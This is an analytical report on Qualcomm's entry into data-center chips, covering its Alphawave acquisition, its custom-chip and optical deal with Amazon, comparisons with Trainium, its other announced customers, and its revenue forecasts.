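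The Amazon release refers to links within Amazon's data-center networks, so the 1.6-terabit products are probably meant mainly for connections between racks. Amazon is investing heavily in such connections. Deutscher reports that the company agreed in June to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from the fiber maker Corning, and that its new network design, RNG, arranges fiber links in a partly random pattern to improve the flow of traffic. Qualcomm also has a DSP, the CO400, that can send data up to 12 miles, far enough to link separate data centers.

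### What Alphawave brought

Qualcomm agreed to buy Alphawave Semi in June 2025 at an enterprise value (the price including debt) of about $2.4 billion. It expected to complete the purchase in early 2026 but did so in December 2025. Pialis had co-founded Alphawave in 2017 to license SerDes designs to other chipmakers. In 2022 Alphawave bought OpenFive, which designed custom chips, and Banias Labs, an Israeli developer of optical DSPs. Qualcomm therefore got a custom-chip business, a range of connectivity products, and the hyperscaler relationships that came with them.

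Pialis is a natural choice to run the data-center division because its earliest revenue comes from the businesses he built. Connectivity products were already selling in fiscal 2026, and custom chips were due to follow in the December quarter, before Qualcomm's new accelerators and server processors. He has worked in semiconductors for 30 years and had dealt with Qualcomm as a supplier before joining it.

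The deal gave Alphawave the scale of a larger company. A hyperscaler takes a risk when it entrusts a large chip to a small supplier that may struggle to get enough wafers. Amon said talks with Alphawave's customers sped up as soon as the purchase closed, because Qualcomm had more manufacturing capacity and could make larger commitments. If so, much of the deal's value comes from combining Alphawave's designs with Qualcomm's purchasing power, which a competitor could not get just by developing a good SerDes.

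Pialis gave this schedule for the connectivity products in June:

| Product | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 224-gigabit SerDes | In production |
| First-generation electrical and optical DSPs, 800 gigabits | In production |
| First-generation coherent-lite | In production |
| Second-generation electrical and optical products with 224-gigabit lanes | Production due by the end of 2026 |
| Third-generation products with 448-gigabit lanes | Due in 2028 |
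| Next-generation coherent-lite | Due in 2028 |

Coherent optics encode data in both the timing and the strength of light waves, so they can carry more data over longer distances than PAM4. Coherent-lite is a simpler version for shorter routes. Qualcomm's customers use it to connect buildings on a campus, and Pialis expects it to be used inside data centers when PAM4 reaches its limits.

Eight second-generation lanes make a 1.6-terabit module, the same speed as the links in the Amazon announcement. Pialis said a leading hyperscaler, which he did not name, had already chosen these products. Production was still months away in June, so Qualcomm's existing 800-gigabit sales are weak evidence of how well it can manufacture the faster parts.

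Qualcomm also plans to put optical components right beside the processor, starting with the AI300 in 2028. This arrangement, called co-packaged optics, removes most of the copper between the processor and the fiber. Pialis expects it to cut power use dramatically. It could also reduce demand for separate optical modules and the DSPs inside them, so Qualcomm may eventually lose some DSP sales to its own newer technology.

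### Competing with its own customers

Qualcomm will sell the AI250 to any buyer, including AWS's cloud competitors, while helping Amazon with chips for the same kind of work. A customer might worry that Qualcomm would learn from the customer's plans or keep the best technology for its own products. Broadcom and Marvell, the best-known custom chip suppliers, do not sell general-purpose AI accelerators of their own, so they can more convincingly promise not to compete with their customers.

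Marvell, which dominates optical DSPs, plans to buy the optical-component maker Lumentum. Liu (2026), in *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*, asks whether optical-module makers will respond by moving their DSP orders elsewhere. Qualcomm would be an obvious alternative, so customers' worry about a supplier's other businesses could help it in optics and hurt it in custom accelerators.

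Qualcomm answers that its own products make it a better custom supplier. Customers can use its processor designs or HBC in their chips, and Pialis said that each custom project gives him a chance to sell them the rest of the range. Sharing these technologies addresses the fear that Qualcomm will hold back its best work, but not concerns about confidentiality. A customer that wants to stay independent also may not welcome a supplier that uses its project to sell it other products.

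Large companies buy from competitors when the product is good enough. Samsung makes its own phone processors, but Amon said on the July call that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips power about 70% of Samsung's flagship devices. Contracts and separate engineering teams can also partly protect a customer's plans. Amazon knows the risks well, since it designs its own accelerators while renting out Nvidia's.

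Protecting a customer from a shortage is harder. Amon said in June that Qualcomm had secured the wafers and memory for its entire $5 billion data-center target for fiscal 2027. In November, Wheatley reported, he told analysts that Qualcomm would probably be doing better with more supply. If Qualcomm had to choose between making more AI250s and more of Amazon's chips, it would have a reason to favor the AI250, its own product, because custom work has a lower margin, unless Amazon's contract guaranteed Amazon a share of the wafers.

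## Why would Amazon, which designs its own chips, buy from Qualcomm?

Amazon probably turned to Qualcomm mainly because it cannot get chips as fast as its customers want them, and because an extra supplier gives it more bargaining power with the others. It does not depend on Qualcomm for a good accelerator, since its own Trainium chips already compete with Nvidia's on cost. In December 2026, Amazon also introduced its own chip for decode, the stage of inference that Qualcomm's HBC targets.

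### The chips Amazon designs

Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, a design company it bought in 2015. Annapurna developed Nitro, a card that handles a server's networking and security, leaving the main processor free for customers' work. Around 2016 Amazon began developing its own main processor, Graviton. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI-model work, said in September that the vast majority of AWS workloads run faster and more cheaply on Graviton (Amazon, 2026). Qualcomm's C1000 server processor would compete with Graviton, so Amazon is unlikely to buy it.

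Trainium is Amazon's AI accelerator, and customers use it heavily for inference despite its name. The current generation, Trainium3, has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 4.9 terabytes a second, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). That is about 60% of the 8 terabytes a second that Tom's Hardware lists for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, reported that Trainium3 matched and sometimes beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. They credit Amazon's very cheap supply chain as well as the chip's design.

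The AI developer Anthropic is Trainium's most important user. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its public models on Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Amazon has installed about a million Trainium2 chips for it. Amazon also runs Bedrock, its service for using AI models, partly on Trainium3. Amazon names several smaller users, including Ricoh, and says Trainium has cut training costs by up to 50% for some customers.

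Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts in October that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). At that rate, it would install about 2.25 million a year. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, or about a million a year (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). More than half of the accelerators Amazon installs may therefore not be Nvidia GPUs, and most of those are presumably Trainium chips.

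Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. In December 2026, Amazon announced that Trainium4 would have ten times Trainium3's computing performance and five times its memory bandwidth. A year earlier the targets were six and four times, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). The table compares Trainium4 with the alternatives. Its Trainium4 row multiplies Trainium3's figures by Amazon's multiples, and the token limits are calculated from memory bandwidth alone.

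| Chip or card | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Most tokens per second, one user, 70 GB model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB | 70 | Available since December 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB | 314 | Available on AWS since December 2026 |
| Trainium4 | 288 GB | 24.5 TB | 350 | Second half of 2027 |
| Qualcomm AI250 | 768 GB | 133 TB | 1,900 | Samples in mid-2027 |

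Qualcomm's card has 27 times the bandwidth of a Trainium3 chip, but only about five times that of a Trainium4. Amazon can also combine the bandwidth of several Trainium chips, so Qualcomm has to offer more bandwidth per dollar or per watt. It has not published a price for the AI250.

Amazon is also starting to compete with companies that sell chips. It plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon could do the same with Graviton. Qualcomm would then be helping a company whose chips compete with the AI250 and possibly the C1000.

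### What Amazon buys from others

Nvidia is Amazon's largest outside supplier of accelerators. Many customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and want to rent them, so Amazon has to offer them no matter how good Trainium becomes.

Marvell helps Amazon design its own chips. It signed a five-year agreement with AWS on custom chips in December 2024, according to Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS*. The agreement also covers optical DSPs, so Marvell was already selling Amazon the kinds of product Qualcomm has now agreed to supply.

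Broadcom's role is less clear. Futurum describes it as a supplier of network switch chips and DSPs to most builders of AI data centers. *Amazon Just Handed Qualcomm a Slice of AWS's AI Buildout* (Duprey, 2026) calls Broadcom an established supplier in AWS's custom-chip program but gives no details of its work.

Amazon's purchases from Cerebras are probably much smaller, but they matter more for judging Qualcomm's chances. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread across it, so it generates tokens very quickly.

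### How Amazon divides inference between chips

Amazon offers a version of inference in Bedrock that uses Trainium for prefill, which processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. Trainium then sends the cache over the network to a Cerebras machine for decode, which generates the answer.

This arrangement makes it easier for Amazon to add another decode chip, because it has already built software that splits a request and moves the cache between two makers' hardware. If Qualcomm's HBC worked as promised, Amazon could use it for decode and keep Trainium for prefill.

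Amazon now has less reason to buy from Qualcomm. On 1 December it introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM chip for decode. Amazon demonstrated it with its new open model, Ergo, which produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Amazon is offering the system only in a limited preview and plans to add capacity over the next few months.

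That speed is close to what Qualcomm hopes to reach. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, Xie and colleagues report. If each parameter takes up one byte, generating 2,200 tokens a second would require reading 121 terabytes a second, close to the 133 that Qualcomm lists for an AI250 card. The required rate could be lower if Amazon compressed the parameters or used speculative decoding. But Amazon has demonstrated its system, while the AI250 has not yet reached customers.

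HBC's remaining advantage would be capacity. Llama 3.3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the KV cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up another 16.4 gigabytes. Two Cerebras wafers could hold the model and one such conversation, while a single AI250 card could hold the model and 42 of them. Amazon could reserve SRAM for customers who pay extra for speed and use HBC for long conversations with AI agents, where Amazon needs to serve many users at once.

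Trainium3SR might be the chip Qualcomm is helping to produce. Its preview on 1 December fits the schedule of the two hyperscaler chips that Qualcomm already had in production in July. But the timing also fits other chips, and neither company has linked Qualcomm to Trainium3SR.

### Cost and power

Amazon has given only a general reason for the deal. AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman said that working with Qualcomm on chips and connectivity would make AWS's infrastructure faster, more efficient and cheaper for customers, as Deutscher reported. Amazon has therefore named lower cost as a motive, and it may also have meant lower power use, since "efficient" could refer to electricity or money. The other motives discussed below are inferences from Amazon's circumstances.

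Cost matters to Amazon because a small saving on each token would be worth a lot across its inference business. DeSantis said the Trainium team looks at memory bandwidth per dollar as well as total bandwidth. He also said he expects most AI computing to go toward inference, which Jassy told analysts already brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue.

A custom chip from Qualcomm should be much cheaper than a merchant chip from Nvidia. Suppose both cost $2,000 to make. At a 30% gross margin, roughly what Qualcomm's guidance implies for custom work, the price would be about $2,900. At a 75% margin, about what Nvidia has earned in recent years, it would be $8,000. But Amazon already gets most of that saving by designing Trainium and using suppliers such as Marvell. To lower Amazon's costs further, Qualcomm has to charge less than Marvell for similar work, get more working chips from each wafer,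 or supply a technology such as HBC that lowers the cost per token.

Power could be another reason to buy from Qualcomm. AWS is on course to double its power capacity between 2025 and the end of 2027, Duprey reports, and DeSantis said some AI workloads are limited by power. Qualcomm estimates four to eight times the performance per watt, which Futurum describes as a comparison with designs that use HBM, as Trainium does. If that estimate held in Amazon's data centers, Amazon could serve far more users before it needed another power connection. But the estimate is Qualcomm's own, and Trainium4 is due to be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, which would shrink any advantage.

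Amazon is also improving the power efficiency of its chips without Qualcomm. According to 智东西, it used AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on the power use of its circuits. The agents did in under a week what used to take months, and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient. Qualcomm's experience with phone batteries is still useful, but its advantage from years of engineering may not last long against tools like these.

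### The shortage of chips

The evidence of a shortage is stronger. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon earnings preview* that Jassy has said AWS's capacity is booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $578 billion of services that AWS had yet to deliver. Amazon (2026) expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double its revenue in two years. When customers are waiting, an accelerator that is somewhat worse than Trainium can still be worth buying.

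Qualcomm could help with manufacturing because it buys wafers and memory on a huge scale and is making fewer phone chips. It says it has secured supplies for its fiscal 2027 data-center target. If Amazon adopted HBC, it could also avoid some of the competition for HBM and the advanced packaging that HBM needs.

But Qualcomm uses the same foundries as its competitors and is short of supply itself. Buying from Qualcomm increases Amazon's total chip supply only if Qualcomm has wafers, memory or packaging capacity that Amazon could not have obtained through Annapurna or Marvell. Otherwise the same factories would make the same number of chips under another company's contract.

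Amazon may also be short of chip designers. In one week it announced Trainium3SR, new Graviton5 machines and the seventh generation of Nitro, while Annapurna was finishing Trainium4 and preparing to sell chips outside AWS. DeSantis expects more chips suited to particular workloads, each of which needs engineers. Hiring Qualcomm for physical design and production would free Annapurna's staff to work on the architecture. Amazon has not said it is short of designers, and its AI agents may soon ease any shortage.

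### Bargaining power, optics and the warrant

Amazon likes to have several suppliers for the same kind of part. Futurum sees this preference at every level of AWS's hardware, and the list of suppliers supports that view. A credible alternative helps Amazon negotiate a lower price from Marvell, whose agreement should expire around the end of 2029.

Amazon has another reason to want an alternative to Marvell. Futurum reports that Marvell has given Google a warrant that vests as Google makes up to $120 billion of purchases, twice the maximum in Qualcomm's deal with Amazon. If Marvell ran short of wafers or engineers, Amazon might have to compete with Google for them.

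For Qualcomm, this is the least reassuring of Amazon's possible motives, because Amazon could get much of the benefit from a small order. Marvell only has to believe that Amazon could move more work to Qualcomm. If Amazon mainly wanted HBC, it would have to order a lot of it to benefit.

Amazon's growing demand for optics is well documented. Besides its fiber purchases from Corning and its new network design, Amazon announced in December that Nitro v7 would support 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the previous version. That is also the top speed in the Qualcomm announcement. The matching speeds don't show that Nitro v7 uses Qualcomm's parts, but servers with faster network cards need faster links between them.

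There is less evidence that optical DSPs in particular are scarce. Amazon could want Qualcomm's DSPs because Marvell cannot make enough, or because Marvell dominates the market and can charge high prices. Amazon obtained a warrant from Applied Optoelectronics in 2025, which shows that it was already lining up suppliers of optical parts.

The Qualcomm warrant probably helped to settle the deal but is unlikely to have been the reason for it. Unless Qualcomm's share price rises sharply, the warrant amounts to a discount of a few percent. Futurum argues that the warrant makes buying elsewhere more expensive for Amazon. That is true if two suppliers offer nearly the same price and performance, as they might for DSPs, but an accelerator that produced tokens 20% more cheaply would easily outweigh the discount.

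### The competition

Marvell is the most direct competitor. It has worked on Amazon's chips for years, and its optical DSPs are the usual choice for hyperscalers. An optical-module maker has to test a new DSP with its lasers and detectors, and Amazon has to test the finished module in its network, so a DSP already in use has an advantage even over a slightly better new one. Qualcomm's best opportunity comes when Amazon moves to a new network speed, because every supplier's DSP then has to be tested again.

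Broadcom has the advantage of size. It expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, according to Duprey, which is 23 times Qualcomm's data-center target for its own fiscal 2027. A company that large can keep big teams working on several customers' chips at once and spread the cost of a new SerDes over far more sales.

MediaTek of Taiwan, Qualcomm's main competitor in Android phone chips, has also moved into custom data-center chips and has worked with Google on accelerators. In late 2025, MediaTek forecast about $1 billion of revenue from this business in 2026. Like Qualcomm, it places large wafer orders and has long experience with low-power chips, so these strengths alone will not set Qualcomm apart. Qualcomm might stand out through HBC or its ability to supply optical DSPs along with the processor.

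Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design unit, is the hardest competitor for Qualcomm to beat because it helps decide what Amazon needs. It sees how customers use Amazon's machines and can design for that work years before an outside supplier hears about it. It also doesn't have to earn a profit on each chip it provides to AWS. Qualcomm will do best where Annapurna doesn't want to do the work or lacks the technology, which may be true of fast SerDes and HBC.

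### Main supplier or spare

Qualcomm would account for a modest part of Amazon's spending even if the deal succeeded. If Amazon spent the maximum of $60 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay Qualcomm $6 billion a year, less than 3% of the $220 billion Amazon expects to invest in 2026. Qualcomm could still become the main supplier of one type of part, such as decode chips or optical DSPs.

| What to watch | If Qualcomm is a main supplier | If Qualcomm is a spare |
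|---|---|---|
| Role in Amazon's chips | Amazon builds HBC or another Qualcomm design into a Trainium generation | Qualcomm handles physical design and production only |
| Software | Amazon adapts Neuron, its Trainium software, to Qualcomm's hardware | Customers need separate Qualcomm software, as with DL2q |
| Use in AWS | Bedrock runs popular models on Qualcomm-based hardware in many regions | AWS offers it in one or two regions |
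| Optical links | Module makers use Qualcomm DSPs in a large share of Amazon's 1.6-terabit modules | Amazon buys them mostly when Marvell's are short |
| Later generations | Amazon orders a second chip before the first is finished | Amazon asks for new bids each time |

The first two signs would be the most informative because they would require time and engineers from Amazon. Amazon would not redesign a chip's memory system or its software just to put pressure on Marvell. Futurum expects evidence on optics to appear in the module makers' supply chains before Qualcomm discloses it.

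Early sales will be harder to interpret than later ones, because during a shortage Amazon may place large orders with a supplier it would not otherwise choose. Its warrant would vest just as fast either way. Once Trainium4 is available in quantity, Amazon will be able to choose between suppliers. If it still buys from Qualcomm then, it will be because it wants Qualcomm's products, not just because it needs more chips.

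## Who else has agreed to use Qualcomm's data-center chips?

Qualcomm's firmest data-center orders come from two companies it has not named, one of which may be Amazon. Both had placed purchase orders for custom chips by July 2026. The customers it has named, apart from Amazon, have promised less. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, has announced how much it hopes to install but has not announced a binding order. Meta has agreed to buy server processors that will not enter production until 2028. Microsoft has praised HBC but has not said it will buy any.

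### HUMAIN

HUMAIN builds data centers and develops AI models with the backing of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Qualcomm in May 2025, within days of its launch. That October, when Qualcomm introduced the AI200 and AI250, the two companies said HUMAIN aimed to deploy 200 megawatts of the new racks, starting in 2026.

At 140 kilowatts a rack, 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 racks, or 80,000 accelerator cards. The number would be lower if the 200 megawatts also covers cooling. Neither company gave a price. Pialis told investors in June that "a few gigawatts" of complete systems would be enough to reach Qualcomm's $15 billion data-center target for fiscal 2029. If he meant about three gigawatts, HUMAIN's 200 megawatts would be worth roughly $1 billion.

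The plan also depends on the US government, which since 2023 has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Washington is willing to approve large sales to the company. It is less clear how the rules apply to Qualcomm, because they depend mainly on how fast a chip calculates, and Qualcomm does not list that figure for the AI250.

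HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in a recorded message at Qualcomm's Investor Day that the two companies "are deploying" new AI infrastructure. He did not say how many racks were running or mention an export license. Pialis introduced HUMAIN as Qualcomm's first data-center customer, but that can only be true of the new products, because AWS has rented out the older Cloud AI 100 since 2023.

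HUMAIN had probably received only a small part of the 200 megawatts by December 2026. Palkhiwala expects HUMAIN to contribute a significant share of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027, but he said accelerator sales would start to grow only in the second half of that year, which begins in late March 2027. If HUMAIN had been receiving hundreds of AI200 racks in 2026, that revenue would have come sooner.

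HUMAIN also has agreements to get accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, and the AMD plan is for 500 megawatts. If Qualcomm's racks are late or disappointing, HUMAIN could use the electricity and floor space for Nvidia's or AMD's chips instead.

### Microsoft

Pialis told the Investor Day audience that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would explain how Microsoft "will be deploying HBC within Azure data centers". Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. In the recorded message that followed, Nadella did not mention Azure or say that Microsoft would deploy anything.

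Nadella said HBC makes AI infrastructure significantly cheaper and faster, and that Microsoft looked forward to "building on that together". He was publicly endorsing a technology that had not yet reached tape-out, and Microsoft's engineers had presumably studied the design first. But he gave no product, quantity or date. Much of his message was about PCs and a new kind of device for AI agents, which Microsoft is also developing with Qualcomm, so Microsoft had reasons to appear at the event even if it did not plan to buy HBC.

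Chris Caso, an analyst at Wolfe Research, later asked which customers were in the fiscal 2027 forecast and mentioned HUMAIN and Microsoft. Palkhiwala confirmed HUMAIN but did not mention Microsoft. The omission would be odd if Microsoft had ordered many HBC accelerators for 2027.

Amon said the same afternoon that Qualcomm had secured memory for its existing "customer commitments" on HBC. At least one customer had therefore promised to buy it, but that could have been HUMAIN, whose plan includes the AI250. Microsoft is most likely among the prospective customers still waiting in July to see working chips. It designs its own Maia accelerators, so like Amazon it can wait.

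### Meta

Meta, unlike Microsoft, has said both that it has an agreement with Qualcomm and what it will buy. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a message at the same event that the company had "entered a multigenerational collaboration for Qualcomm to supply CPUs to our data centers". Pialis identified the first of these server processors as the C1000.

Meta has not announced a quantity, a price or a minimum purchase. Large buyers usually test a new processor before they order it in volume, so much still depends on whether the C1000 arrives on time in 2028 and runs as fast as Qualcomm expects. Meta can buy server processors from Intel and AMD until then, and could continue afterward.

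Meta already uses Qualcomm chips in its Quest headsets and AI glasses, which makes it more likely that Zuckerberg's endorsement was based on experience with the supplier. But server processors are a different product, and Qualcomm has not sold one since Centriq.

Amon said every hyperscaler had given Qualcomm detailed requirements for the processor it wanted in 2028. Those requirements help Qualcomm design a chip, but a customer can give the same requirements to several suppliers. Meta is the only hyperscaler that has publicly announced a supply agreement for the processor.

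### European gigafactories and Hugging Face

Qualcomm has also signed memoranda to supply the European Union's planned AI gigafactories. The European Commission wants to help finance up to five of these data centers, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, so that European companies and researchers depend less on foreign computing services. A gigafactory using only Qualcomm cards would need nearly 1,800 racks, more than HUMAIN's whole plan.

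A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention and does not oblige anyone to buy. The groups that want to build gigafactories have to win EU support, raise private money and find enough electricity before they can order chips, and they may well divide their orders among several chipmakers. The low power use of Qualcomm's chips should appeal to them, since electricity is expensive in much of Europe. Any large sale is probably years away.

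Hugging Face, whose website hosts openly available AI models, did not announce a purchase of its own and is better described as a sales partner than a customer. Amon said in June that Hugging Face would help create demand for Dragonfly chips and make its inference services work on them. This could bring Qualcomm smaller customers, who would otherwise have to prepare the models themselves.

### The two custom-chip customers

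Qualcomm (2026) mentioned its project with the first of the two unnamed hyperscalers on its April results call. Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked whether the chip was a CPU, an accelerator or a networking chip. Amon said only that the customer was large and that the companies were thinking about several generations.

By Investor Day, Qualcomm had two such customers. Palkhiwala said that each would bring in more than $1 billion in fiscal 2027, and that custom silicon would be the largest part of that year's data-center revenue. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether Qualcomm already had orders for the full $5 billion it was forecasting. Palkhiwala said only that the company had high confidence in the forecast, which suggests that some of the orders were still to come.

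Both customers have placed purchase orders, and Qualcomm had started making wafers for them by late July. These orders are stronger evidence than any of the public endorsements, because a purchase order normally commits the customer to pay for a stated quantity, and Qualcomm would be unlikely to use scarce wafers on a customized chip without one. However, the orders may cover only the first batches, and Qualcomm has not disclosed their size.

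Revenue from both was due to begin in the December quarter. Qualcomm will not report results for that quarter until early 2027, so investors do not yet know whether the chips shipped on time.

### Could ByteDance be one of them?

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the best-documented candidate other than Amazon. On Investor Day, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two companies were discussing custom chips based partly on Alphawave's technology. One of Reuters' sources said the talks involved video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of the year. These chips compress and convert video, which TikTok handles in large amounts.

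That schedule matches the December quarter and implies that most of the design was already finished, as was probably true of both unnamed customers' chips.

Amon's comments on the July call also suggest that Qualcomm has a Chinese data-center customer. When an analyst asked how US restrictions on China might affect the data-center business, Amon replied that "for the engagements we have today we're not restricted", and compared Qualcomm with other companies that supply China (LSEG). If Qualcomm had no such customer, it would have been simpler to say so. A video chip would also be easier to export than an AI accelerator, since the US rules target chips that do AI arithmetic very quickly.

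This theory has two problems. First, Reuters' sources said the companies had signed nothing, yet Pialis announced on the same day that Qualcomm had won both deals. The sources may have been slightly out of date, or ByteDance may have been a third prospect. Second, the expected revenue is high for video chips. At $1,000 each, ByteDance would have to buy a million of them in a year to spend $1 billion.

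ByteDance is also working with Qualcomm on a server processor, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). Chen reports that the partnership is meant to speed up development and help ByteDance secure manufacturing capacity. This processor cannot be the source of the December revenue, because ByteDance was aiming for mass production in the second half of 2027. But it could be one of the later products that Qualcomm expects from its custom-chip customers.

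ByteDance has not committed to a single supplier. In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was in advanced talks with MediaTek. ByteDance is large enough to use both suppliers, so a MediaTek deal wouldn't rule out an order from Qualcomm, though it may limit how much that business grows.

### Is Amazon the other?

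Palkhiwala called both customers "global scale hyperscalers", a description that fits only a handful of companies. Amazon clearly fits it. Microsoft and Meta also fit, and appearing at Investor Day does not rule out either company as one of the two, since a company can announce one product and keep another secret. HUMAIN does not fit, and Palkhiwala listed it separately.

The wording of the announcements does little to show whether Amazon was the April customer. Qualcomm described both the April customer and the Amazon deal as multi-generation, but it said much the same about Meta. Telecompaper's *Amazon endorses Qualcomm server chips in major order* reported that Amazon and Qualcomm were "expanding their collaboration". That could mean Amazon was already a custom-chip customer, but it could equally refer to the Cloud AI 100 machines that AWS has offered for three years.

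Qualcomm's forecast is a better clue. In June, before announcing the Amazon deal, Qualcomm set its $5 billion target for fiscal 2027. In November, according to Wheatley, Amon was still forecasting a little over $5 billion. If Amazon were a new customer placing large orders for 2027, Qualcomm would probably have raised the target. The simplest explanation is that the target already included Amazon. But Amazon's purchases might start after fiscal 2027, or Qualcomm might have no spare wafers to make more chips that year.

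The timing of the warrant, however, is weak evidence that Amazon is not one of the two unnamed customers. Both had placed purchase orders by 29 July, while Amazon received its first vested shares on 3 September, in return for an "initial" purchase commitment. If Amazon had already ordered chips in July, Qualcomm would have had less need to reward a first commitment five weeks later. But the companies may have negotiated the orders and the warrant together and signed the warrant last, as often happens with complicated agreements.

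Amazon is therefore probably one of the two unnamed hyperscalers, and ByteDance is the most likely candidate for the other. If Amazon is one of them, the September deal was partly a public announcement of business Qualcomm had already described to investors, and adding Amazon to the two would count it twice. If it is not, Qualcomm has three large custom-chip customers and depends less on each.

### The optical customers

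Qualcomm has between one and three hyperscaler customers for its optical and other connectivity chips. In June, Pialis said that a first major hyperscaler had approved the chips for use and would bring in meaningful revenue over the next four quarters. Amazon's optical agreement followed in September, and in November Amon mentioned a deal with an unnamed hyperscaler. All three customers could be Amazon, though the November one may well be another company.

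These parts are easier to sell than accelerators. They follow industry standards, so a customer can try them in some of its links without rewriting any software. The customer can replace them just as easily. Approval allows it to order a part but doesn't require it to.

### How the commitments compare

The table ranks customers by how firmly they have promised to buy, not by how much they might spend. Amazon has made an initial purchase commitment, but it ranks just below the two unnamed customers because neither Amazon nor Qualcomm has said that production of Amazon's chips has begun. HUMAIN is above Meta because Qualcomm expects revenue from HUMAIN in fiscal 2027, while Meta's processors are two years away. Microsoft is last because it has not even announced an intention to buy, although it could become a far larger customer than the gigafactories.

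| Rank | Customer | Product | Quantity announced | Form of commitment | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two unnamed hyperscalers | Custom chips | None; Qualcomm expects over $1 billion from each in fiscal 2027 | Purchase orders | First revenue due in the December quarter |
| 2 | Amazon | Custom inference chips and optical parts | None; the $60 billion is a ceiling for the warrant | Initial purchase commitment of undisclosed size | No deliveries announced under the September deal |
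| 3 | Unnamed optical hyperscaler (November) | Optical connectivity chips | None | Deal, terms undisclosed | No deliveries announced |
| 4 | HUMAIN | AI200 and AI250 racks | 200 megawatts | Deployment target | Amount undisclosed, probably small |
| 5 | Meta | C1000 server processor and its successors | None | Supply agreement, terms undisclosed | Nothing; production is due in 2028 |
| 6 | EU AI gigafactories | AI data-center chips | None | Memoranda | No deliveries announced |
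| 7 | Microsoft | HBC | None | Statement of interest | Nothing; the first HBC product is due in 2027 |

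## How much revenue could the deal bring, and what could hold it back?

Amazon would pay Qualcomm an average of $6 billion a year if it reached the warrant's $60 billion ceiling in ten years. Payments cannot start at that rate, because Qualcomm's fiscal 2027 target for all its data-center customers is only $5 billion. The main limit for now is the shortage of chips. Later, revenue will depend more on whether Amazon keeps ordering new generations of chips. Custom-chip sales will also probably have a lower gross margin than the phone sales they replace.

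### How the forecast has moved

In July 2025 Qualcomm was in advanced talks with a leading hyperscaler and expected revenue from it in fiscal 2028, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *QUALCOMM Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. That November it expected material data-center revenue from fiscal 2027, according to StatementDog's *高通 (QCOM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese account of the results call. The two dates are not directly comparable, because the first applied to a single hyperscaler and the second to the whole data-center business, which by then included the racks planned for HUMAIN.

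Custom chips then moved ahead of the racks, once Qualcomm owned Alphawave's custom-chip business.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Revenue from one hyperscaler in fiscal 2028 |
| November 2025 | Material data-center revenue from fiscal 2027 |
| June 2026 | $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and more than $15 billion in fiscal 2029 |
| November 2026 | More than $650 million in the December quarter; $5 billion for fiscal 2027 unchanged |

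Qualcomm's data-center sales would have to grow 73% a year for two years to rise from $5 billion to $15 billion. Amon said in July that the growth would come from more custom chips for existing customers, HBC accelerators and server processors (LSEG). Two of those three products are not yet on sale.

The Register, a technology news site, considered Qualcomm's $15 billion target modest beside the sales of established suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Qualcomm намерена заработать в 2029 году на чипах для ЦОД $15 млрд* (2026). That makes the target a little easier to believe, since Qualcomm could reach it without taking much business from Nvidia or Broadcom.

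### The $650 million is a forecast

Reports of the November results differ on when Qualcomm earns the $650 million. Wheatley reported it as data-center revenue for the September quarter. Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2*, described it as a December-quarter target that management set on the 4 November call.

The reported figures support Prior. Handsets, cars and IoT together brought in $9.015 billion in the September quarter, according to figures in EconoTimes. That matches Prior's $9 billion total for the chip business, so the total can't include a separate $650 million.

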